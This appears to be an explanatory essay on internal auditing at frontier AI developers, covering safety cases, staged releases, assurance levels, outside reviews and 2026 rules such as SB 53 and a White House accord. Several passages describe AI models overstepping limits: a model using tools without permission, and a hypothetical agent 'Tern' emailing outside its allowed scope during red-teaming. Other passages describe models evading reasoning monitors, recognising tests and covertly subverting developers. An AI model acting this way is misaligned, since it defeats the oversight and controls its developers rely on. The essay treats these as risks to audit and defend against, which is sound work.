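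An internal auditor can also check numbers that outsiders cannot. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the published values come from the company's own code and that third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

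An internal auditor with access to the code, the text and an archived model could recalculate the perplexity in an afternoon and check whether OpenAI had reported it correctly. This would not establish that perplexity is a good guide to danger, since a model that reasons for an hour before answering could be much more capable than its perplexity suggests.

Records also need protection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the practices OpenAI proposed in September 2026 include storing transcripts of what agents do in a form that nobody can edit later. The company also suggested tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stopping training if the rate reaches a set level. An auditor could check these controls by trying to alter a stored transcript and by comparing the recorded rates with the dates on which training continued.

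However, a sound process may miss the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and then restored limited access.

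A company could keep a list of serious problems that appear after testing, recording which evaluation should have caught each one and why it did not. If testing missed four of the last five serious problems, a clean test result deserves little weight, however carefully staff produced it. An empty list is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the evaluations are good or that nobody looks for problems after launch.

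### A safety case, claim by claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from other safety-critical industries. A safety case breaks "this is safe enough" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reader who disagrees can point to the claim they think fails.

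On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star." It conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes, so a release decision would need a separate case.

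thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By 18 November, when it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it had introduced safety cases.

OpenAI had also signed agreements two days earlier with four outside organisations, whose first assessments were meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test. An auditor reading a safety case built on them would look for evidence that could defeat each one:

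| Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers | Training tasks that rewarded the model for getting around a restriction |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | One convincing case of subversion, or signs that the model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | An attempt in the logs, or a period with no logs |
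| Staff could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Planted examples that the monitors miss |

The claim about internal use depends largely on the last claim, because an absence of attempts in the logs is reassuring only if staff would have recognised one. The auditor should therefore start with detection. OpenAI had already found that models of the Astra class could evade monitors of their written reasoning when told to, which is a specific reason to test the detection claim rigorously.

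When a claim fails, the auditor traces what depended on it. Suppose the logs of internal use are missing for two weeks in July. The company can still argue from the tests and the training records, but it has to rewrite the argument without the claim about internal use and should show the new version to the people who approved the release.

Checking a safety case claim by claim covers only the claims it contains. Apollo's four claims are about deliberate subversion, so a model that carelessly deleted a customer's files would not contradict any of them. A safety case is also written to persuade. An auditor could ask someone who had no part in writing it to spend two days using the same evidence to build a case that the system is dangerous.

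The terms of access can limit what an outside assessor reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but argued it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. An internal auditor could ordinarily report conversations with employees to the board.

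### Staged releases and approvals that expire

A company can also limit how much harm an unknown risk could do before anyone discovers it. Staff give the model to a few users with narrow permissions, and decide in advance which events would stop the release, who would stop it and when the approval expires. If nothing goes wrong, they widen access and set new limits.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Leading-edge training takes place without live internet access. After the review of Astra, the company planned to give its most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to other defenders. It also expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

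An auditor would examine who can refuse a release. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review release decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The auditor would ask which decisions the group did not review, and why.

A first stage with no detected incidents doesn't rule out many incidents in a larger one. Suppose Tern's first customers run 10,000 sessions and nobody finds an unauthorised action. If the monitoring would have caught every one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000 sessions. If the company then opens the model to everyone and customers run a million sessions a month, there would be about 300 unauthorised actions a month at that limit. If it expands to 100,000 sessions instead, there would be about 30. The company should choose a next stage small enough that it could cope with the number of unauthorised actions at the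 upper limit.

The first customers differ from later ones because a developer naturally starts with vetted organisations, which are the least likely to misuse the model. Their sessions can provide good evidence about what the model does without being instructed to, but almost none about deliberate misuse.

Triggers should be defined with numbers. Anthropic's 2025 standard required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. For Tern, triggers might include a single confirmed action outside its permissions and any hour in which the monitor was not running. "Serious concerns about safety" would be a poor trigger because people could argue at length about whether a concern is serious.

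An expiry date makes the company decide again instead of letting an approval continue by default. The date should depend on the evidence that will go out of date soonest. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about logging, access controls and monitoring as more durable than assurance about a model's behaviour, so an approval that rests mainly on jailbreak tests should expire sooner than one that rests on the model having no connection to the internet.

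Staging can't help with a harm that is complete the first time it happens. If one user in the first stage obtains instructions for a weapon, withdrawing the model does not take those instructions back. Staging also doesn't help if nobody notices the trigger event. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, ran without a filter for eleven months before anyone noticed.

### A finding on R5

R5 is the risk that Tern acts outside its authorised scope, and the controls against it are the technical limits (C6) and the monitor (C7). The company has no reliable estimate of how often Tern will overstep. To make the example definite, suppose its safety framework says that Tern may change nothing outside a customer's own systems unless a person approves the change first. Here is what the auditors do, with invented results:

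| Approach | Work on R5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the higher risk | Treat Tern as a model that will try to overstep | The controls have to work without its cooperation |
| State the attacker | Two security engineers and a copy of Tern, trained to comply with every request, try to get past the limits for ten days in a sealed system | None of 300 attempts through the code, file and browsing tools succeeds. The first attempt through email does |
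| Audit the measurement | Read the transcripts behind the staff's estimate that Tern oversteps in 0.5% of sessions | Tern seems to suspect a test in many of them, so the auditors do not use the estimate |
| Check the safety case | Look for evidence against the claim that C7 stops whatever gets past C6 | C7 catches 38 of 40 staged actions, but takes eight seconds |
| Limit the release | Review the plan for the first stage | 40 vetted customers for 90 days, with no rule for withdrawal until the auditors ask for one |

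The assumption in the first row is cautious but plausible. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. So a company can't assume that its next model will behave well just because its current one does.

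The auditors had already graded the missing limit on email as a high-severity failure. The new tests showed that C7 is unreliable as well as slow. It missed 2 of 40, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate at about 15%. C7 is therefore useful as a second layer, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on email.

The auditors could defend a finding like this one:

> The safety framework requires that Tern change nothing outside a customer's own systems unless a person approves the change first. The company does not know how often Tern will try to do so, and the auditors express no view on this but assumed that it will try. For the code, file and browsing tools, the technical limits met this requirement in testing, blocking all 300 attempts to get past them, though a more skilled or more patient attacker might still succeed. The controls on the email tool do not meet the requirement.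 Engineers added the tool after the security team had agreed the list of limits, nobody updated the list, and the monitor is too slow to compensate. The company should withhold the email tool until each message requires a person's approval and the auditors have tested that change. This finding covers only the weights and settings whose fingerprints appear in the annex. It expires after 90 days, or sooner if anyone changes the weights, tools or permissions, or if Tern makes one confirmed change outside a customer's systems without approval.

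The finding gives the board a definite reason to withhold one tool and a limited reason to allow three others, but the auditors do not conclude that the risk is low. How firmly they could word the finding would depend on the level of assurance the board had asked for.

The requirement itself might still be too weak. For example, Tern could do great damage inside a customer's own systems if the customer were a power company. The auditors would have to raise that separately, as a question about the criteria. They could use a definition of severe harm such as the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. They could then ask which customers could suffer a disaster on that scale, even though nobody can say how likely one is. The company could keep those customers out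 of the first stage.

### How banks and nuclear regulators cope

Banks face a similar problem. A bank may use a statistical model to estimate its losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. Nobody can wait long enough to see whether the estimate is right. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on such models.

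The guidance asked banks to validate a model by checking that its theory and assumptions made sense, monitoring it as conditions changed, and comparing its predictions with real outcomes where there were any. A bank can do little of this comparison for a once-in-a-thousand loss, but it can test the model on ordinary years and see how much the estimate moves when an assumption changes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and standing to get the model changed.

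Under the supervisory guidance SR 11-7, internal auditors were to check that validation took place and was sound, without repeating it. An auditor at an AI developer could treat evaluations the same way. Supervisors revise such guidance, so anyone who wants to use SR 11-7 as a formal criterion should first confirm which text is in force.

SR 11-7 also accepted conservative adjustments for uncertainty, but warned that their effect in a complex model may not be obvious and that a bank may use them as an excuse not to improve the model. Precautionary designation carries the same temptation, because a company that has already adopted the stricter safeguards has less reason to pay for a study of whether they were necessary or sufficient.

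Banks are in a better position than AI developers. A bank has years of data on ordinary losses, while a developer has almost no record of AI-assisted disasters of any size. A bank also holds capital that absorbs at least some of the loss if its model is wrong, but the public has no comparable protection if a developer underestimates its model's risks.

Nuclear regulators deal with even rarer events. A regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a serious accident to show, from operating experience alone and with 95% confidence, that such accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors would need 300 years to accumulate that much experience.

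Engineers instead estimate the rate of an accident by breaking it into steps. They start with an event such as a burst pipe, ask whether each safety system would respond, and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, for which they have data. The first large American study of this kind appeared in 1975. Three years later, a review panel found the method valuable but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

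American regulators therefore use these estimates alongside an older method that doesn't need a probability. They assume that certain accidents will happen and require the plant to survive them even if a safety component also fails. The auditors treated R5 similarly, assuming that Tern would try to overstep and asking what would stop it.

The older method depends on how good its list of accidents is. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded most of the backup generators at once. The AI equivalent would be an attacker whom the company had declared out of scope, using a single method that defeats both the classifier and the monitoring.

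The step-by-step estimates are worth making because valves of the same type fail in similar ways year after year. But a new AI model may behave differently from the last one, and attackers adapt to its protections. A nuclear operator also has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse a licence, whereas at Tern's company the board would hear the cases for and against the release, and the company would profit from it.

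### The paperwork objection

Most of these approaches look at how a company reached its decision, and critics of auditing have long complained that this rewards paperwork. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. At an AI developer, staff might write review notes instead of red-teaming for another week.

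Anthropic's 2025 security standard shows how easily this can happen. It anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its staff had "security and security-adjacent roles" and counted the commitment as fulfilled. In a company of 1,000, that would be 52 people. If an auditor decided that three of them were not really doing security work, the share would fall to 4.9% and the company would miss the target, even though the same people were protecting the weights.

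Anthropic has since moved away from fixed lists of safeguards for future models. Version 3.4 of its policy calls such lists "overly rigid" and focuses instead on the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge which arguments are adequate.

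A written safety argument can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as a box-ticking exercise and missed the dangers it was meant to identify.

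An auditor can best answer the objection by choosing tests that a company can't pass with paperwork alone. For example, Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to model weights. The auditor could read the approval records, but asking an engineer to try to get the weights without approval takes less time, and the company can't pass that test by improving its forms. The same is true of staging a forbidden action, planting an example for a monitor to catch, or trying to deploy an altered copy of a model.

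Decisions are harder to test in this way, because nobody can stage a board meeting about a dangerous model and expect the directors to behave as they would in a real one. For C5, the auditor depends on records and interviews, so the objection is strongest there. It helps a little if the auditor looks for decisions that changed after someone challenged them, and asks executives separately before a launch what result would stop it, to see whether their answers agree.

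Auditors can also reduce the paperwork they cause by recommending that staff stop writing review notes that have never affected a finding or a decision. According to the permission policy at Tern's company, every tool had a limit, so an auditor who read only the policy would have recorded C6 as complete. The auditors learned that C6 was incomplete when the sealed copy of Tern sent an email.

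## What an auditor can conclude, and how far others can rely on it

Auditors give a level of assurance so that directors who read the finding on Tern's tools know how much evidence supports it. Reasonable assurance means the auditors had enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, though still possible. Limited assurance means they had less, perhaps because they had little time or could not see some of the records. If they have too little evidence for even a limited conclusion, they should decline to give one.

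The wording differs too. With reasonable assurance, auditors state that a control meets the criteria. With limited assurance, they state only that they found nothing to suggest that it doesn't. Here is how they might report on the limits on Tern's code tool, depending on the work they did:

| Level | What the auditors did | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Attacked the limits in a sealed copy of Tern, and confirmed that the servers due to launch have the same settings | "In the auditors' opinion, the limits on the code tool meet the safety framework's requirement in all material respects." |
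| Limited assurance | Read the security team's test report and interviewed two engineers | "Nothing the auditors saw suggests that the limits on the code tool fail to meet the requirement. The auditors did not test the limits themselves." |
| No conclusion | Asked for the test report and a sealed copy, and received neither | "The auditors do not have enough evidence to conclude whether the limits meet the requirement. The board should not read this as a pass." |

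The limited wording can sound more reassuring than it is. If the auditors had read only the permission policy for the email tool, they could truthfully have written that nothing they saw suggested a problem, and customers would have received a model that could email anyone.

Declining to reach a conclusion is different from concluding that a control fails. The auditors had plenty of evidence that the email tool's controls did not meet the requirement. Under Tern's sign-off gate (C5), a missing or unclear result also counts as unmet. Without that rule, executives would have a reason to withhold evidence from the auditors, since a missing conclusion would hurt the launch less than a negative one.

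### How access limits the conclusion

Gomez and colleagues link the level of assurance to four kinds of information. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and written procedures show how it has designed its controls. Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records show what staff do in practice, and logs, test results and model weights show what the technical controls do. An auditor who sees only the first two kinds can judge a control's design but not whether it works.

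A gap between documented procedures and daily practice can be deadly. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of daily operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

An auditor can reach a useful conclusion from documents alone if the conclusion is narrow enough. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR did not need the weights to recommend improvements. But a review like this cannot establish that staff applied the method properly.

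If a company will not provide technical access even in a secure room, Gomez and colleagues think its auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A company can also restrict access instead of refusing it. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini for a fixed period and at a limited rate, so Apollo could look for scheming but could not copy the reasoning in bulk.

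Auditors can usually give different levels of assurance for different claims about the same release. Tern's auditors might give reasonable assurance that the company launched the weights it tested, because they can recompute the fingerprints. They might give only limited assurance about how the misuse classifier handles new jailbreaks, and none about the probability of a catastrophe. A single opinion on "the safety of the release" would either be too weak to be useful or obscure which claims have the least assurance. Giving a separate conclusion for each requirement avoids this.

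### Whether auditors should approve releases

A company may ignore auditors who can only report, which is one reason to give them a veto over releases. Another is that they are the people inside the company with the most access and the least to gain from a launch. Some launches, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed, so a critical audit report a month later is of little use. A veto would also give executives a strong reason to involve the auditors early and answer their questions fully.

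The main argument against giving auditors a veto is that they would later have to examine their own decision. If they approve Tern in March and it causes harm in September, they have a motive to find that the approval was sound. The IIA's standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. With a major release about every 110 days, auditors who approved every one would always have a decision from the previous 12 months, so nobody on the team could audit release decisions.

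A veto could also make other people less careful, and it would turn the audit from an independent check into another approval step. An engineer who doubts a test result may let it pass because the auditors will look at it, and an executive can say afterwards that the auditors approved.

It seems better to give someone other than the auditors the power to stop a launch, and to make sure the board hears from the auditors before sign-off. Tern's sign-off gate already gives the chief risk officer that power. The auditors could send the directors a two-page statement before every release, on the same terms as an unresolved objection. The directors would receive it two working days ahead, and the launch would be on hold until the board answered. The statement would list every requirement, the auditors' conclusion and level of assurance for each, and any serious finding that management has not fixed.

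This differs from a veto because the board can consider factors outside the scope of the audit. For example, an update to Tern might fail one requirement but fix a flaw that attackers are already using, making waiting more dangerous than releasing it. The auditors would report the unmet requirement, and the board would decide whether to release the update.

The arrangement can still become a veto in practice. Few directors would want to sign a document overruling a written warning about a dangerous model, and the auditors know this when they choose their words. That is probably acceptable, since it makes a risky launch harder without making the auditors responsible for approving the safe ones. The statement can also have no effect, if busy directors approve every release without reading it.

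Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also oversee discussions of evaluation results and challenge biased interpretations. This would catch optimistic interpretations before they reached the board. But auditors who propose a new interpretation, or persuade a team to change its own, become part of the work they are auditing. They can safely ask what evidence supports an interpretation.

### Pay, pressure and skill

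Auditors who report to the board are still not independent if an executive decides what they earn. A board committee should appoint the chief audit executive, set their pay and approve any dismissal. AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, which gives auditors a stake in a successful launch even without a launch bonus. A company could pay its auditors only in cash, or at least keep launch dates and sales out of their targets.

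Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. At Tern's company, an executive might ask the auditors to change a finding from "high" to "medium", or to postpone an audit until after the launch because the engineers are busy. Either request could be reasonable, but directors can look for a pattern by comparing draft findings with final ones, asking why planned audits did not happen, and meeting the chief audit executive without managers present.

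Pressure on auditors is likely because audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and other work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that repeating the assessment could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and cites Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But an audit of catastrophic risks would probably not have caught a chatbot's factual error, which weakens the example.

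Even auditors under no pressure may lack the skill to find problems. Few people know both AI and internal auditing, and Schuett recommends that developers train experienced auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. A specialist who moves from the safety team to the audit team may have to test a filter they recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period.

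Independence also makes an audit team useful to staff who want to report a concern. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Auditors could report this to the board without the lead's permission while keeping the sensitive details inside the company. Staff will use this route only if they believe management does not control the auditors.

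### Who does the work, and how fast

Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems, can follow a repair over several months and work within the company's own security. The specialists supply skills that the team lacks and make it harder to accuse the company of assessing its own work. But this arrangement requires more coordination, since someone has to decide who is responsible for each finding and which documents the specialists may see. In the most sensitive cases, only the chief audit executive might see the evidence.

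A fully outsourced team is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but it requires the company to share the most secrets. An audit firm that also sells consulting to the company has an incentive to be lenient. A company can change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced function in 2018, moved to a mix of outsourced and in-house staff, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

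Making audits fast enough for model releases is harder. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even high-risk industries rarely do it more often, because each audit takes several weeks of everyone's time. Auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance. Eight weeks is about half the time between major model releases, and auditors can't start testing a model until a version of it exists.

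Auditors can save time by testing separately what changes with each model and what does not. Tern's auditors could test the deployment system, the log storage and the staffing of the alert desk in a quiet month. Before a launch, they would recompute the fingerprints, examine any tool, permission or setting that had changed since the last audit, and run new attacks on the classifier. With a list of changed tools, they would have found the missing limit on email in about an hour.

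Software can do some of this continuously. For example, a program could compare fingerprints at every deployment and alert the auditors to a mismatch. Someone then has to audit that program, and perhaps any other program used to check it. Planting a mismatch every month and confirming that the alert arrives is an easy way to test the program without adding another one to audit.

The audit plan can also go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A plan that the board approved in January might have ranked cyber misuse low. The IIA requires auditors to reassess risks at least once a year and recommends a quarterly review, which takes little besides the chief audit executive's time.

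### Evidence that internal audit works

No published study shows the effects of internal audit at an AI developer, so the evidence comes from other industries. Carcello and colleagues (2020) compared units of one multinational company that had an internal audit with units that did not. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. This comparison is better than a before-and-after study because it accounts for changes that affected the whole company. But it covers only one company and measures perceptions, and managers may feel safer after an audit whether or not anything has improved.

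Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) measured something closer to an outcome. In their survey of fraud at 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, those with internal auditors were more likely to detect and report fraud than those without. Organisations that outsourced the whole function did worse than those that kept at least part of it in-house, which fits the preference of Gomez and colleagues for a mixture. Internal audit may not have caused these differences, since a company that cares about fraud may both hire auditors and look harder for fraud. Studies that link internal audit to better financial performance have a similar weakness, because profitable companies can afford better auditors.

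Fraud is also much easier to detect than a dangerous AI model, because auditors know what false invoices look like and accountants have been finding them for centuries. These studies support the claim that an independent person who looks for broken controls will find some, but they provide little evidence that the same person would notice a model hiding its abilities.

An internal audit can find a weakness without preventing a breach, as happened at Equifax. According to a 2019 report by a United States Senate subcommittee, an internal audit in 2015 found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not patched, and the company never carried out a follow-up audit. In 2017, attackers used a different flaw, for which a patch was available, to take personal data on about 147 million people.

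The repair failed, so better auditors might not have prevented this. At Tern's company, the auditors should repeat the original test before they close a finding, and list any overdue repair in the statement the board receives before a release. Directors would then at least know if they were approving a launch while the weekend gap in monitoring was still open.

### What outside reviewers add

The public does not normally see internal audit reports. If a developer announces that its internal auditors reviewed a release, a customer cannot tell whether the auditors spent ten days attacking the model or only read a policy. The announcement is informative only if it states the criteria, the model version, the level of assurance and anything the auditors could not examine. Even then, the customer has to trust auditors whom the developer pays.

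Outside reviewers can reduce this problem. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with the overall rating but criticised some of the reasoning.

According to METR, the unpublished material it saw included an unredacted internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier assessments, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross a threshold for autonomy. METR also wrote down the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them in a checklist. Gomez and colleagues say the resulting assurance rested mainly on Anthropic's answers rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

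In audit terms, the checklist was inquiry, meaning evidence gathered by asking questions. The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic answered in good faith, and a developer determined to mislead them probably could have. METR could not publish the answers, so readers have to rely on its judgement of answers that it largely had to take on trust.

Internal auditors could strengthen such a review considerably. If the company wrote in an answer that its logs covered all internal use of a model, the auditors could compare the logs with server records before the company sent the answer to the outside reviewer. The reviewer would still choose the questions, which matters because a company may not think to ask itself awkward questions.

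Later reviews show that METR is willing to disagree in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could have improved some of the analysis. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

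Part of that argument rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Its position was closer to an auditor's refusal to conclude than to a finding that the risk was high. The review appeared about three months after the report, long enough for a developer to release another model.

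Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that an independent third party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give both the board and the public some assurance. They also expect drawbacks, including the risk of leaks and damage to the company's reputation. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review to make it easier for developers to start.

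A compliance review checks whether the company did what it promised, whereas METR assesses whether the company's argument about risk is sound. For Tern, a compliance reviewer could confirm that the chief risk officer marked every requirement before the executives signed. Tern could pass that review and still be dangerous if the requirements were too weak.

Adding reviewers can still leave gaps in coverage. Schuett notes that directors can suffer from "assurance fatigue" while gaps remain between the reports they receive. A board might have one report on Tern's hacking ability, another on its honesty and a third on security certificates, and still not know that nobody reads alerts on Sundays. Schuett recommends that reviewers use the same terms and thresholds and, where appropriate, submit a single report. For Tern, the chief audit executive could add a column to the risk and control matrix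 naming whoever last tested each control, and show the directors which controls nobody has tested.

### What laws and public commitments require

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring internal audit among the main rules on advanced AI. Under Commitment 8, someone must give the board assurance about systemic risk, for example a chief audit executive or a head of internal audit. An internal audit function "or equivalent" must support that person, along with external assurance where appropriate. A company could try to pass off its safety team as the equivalent.

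California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. But the law does not require the company to have internal auditors or hire external ones. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which gives executives a practical reason to have such statements checked before making them.

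New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles the Californian law. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but not to employ or hire an auditor. A company would need to check California's 2026 audit laws and Illinois's SB 315 separately before concluding that no state requires an audit.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the most explicit about auditing and has the least legal force. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, along with President Trump. As quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, it commits each company to four layers:

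- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that ensures the controls work and that someone repairs any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

| Rule | Legal force | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
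| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Voluntary to sign, but signatories can use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, or an equivalent | Where appropriate |
| California, SB 53 | Law | Not required | Not required, but the framework has to describe any use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Not required | Not required |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An internal team, whose independence is unclear | Yes |

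The Accord's internal team may or may not be an audit function. The board committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that it is. But the team also has to ensure that problems are repaired, which is normally a manager's job. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the team is there to make sure the company puts the controls in place smoothly, which is closer to the work of risk staff. A company that wants internal audit in the professional sense should have the team test repairs and managers make them.

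The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Each company can also choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this as a way to avoid the drawbacks of government licensing, but it also allows a company to pick the auditor it expects to be most lenient. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the accord indirectly by acting against companies that break public promises.

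At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and would have to begin with the company's own safety framework as the criteria.
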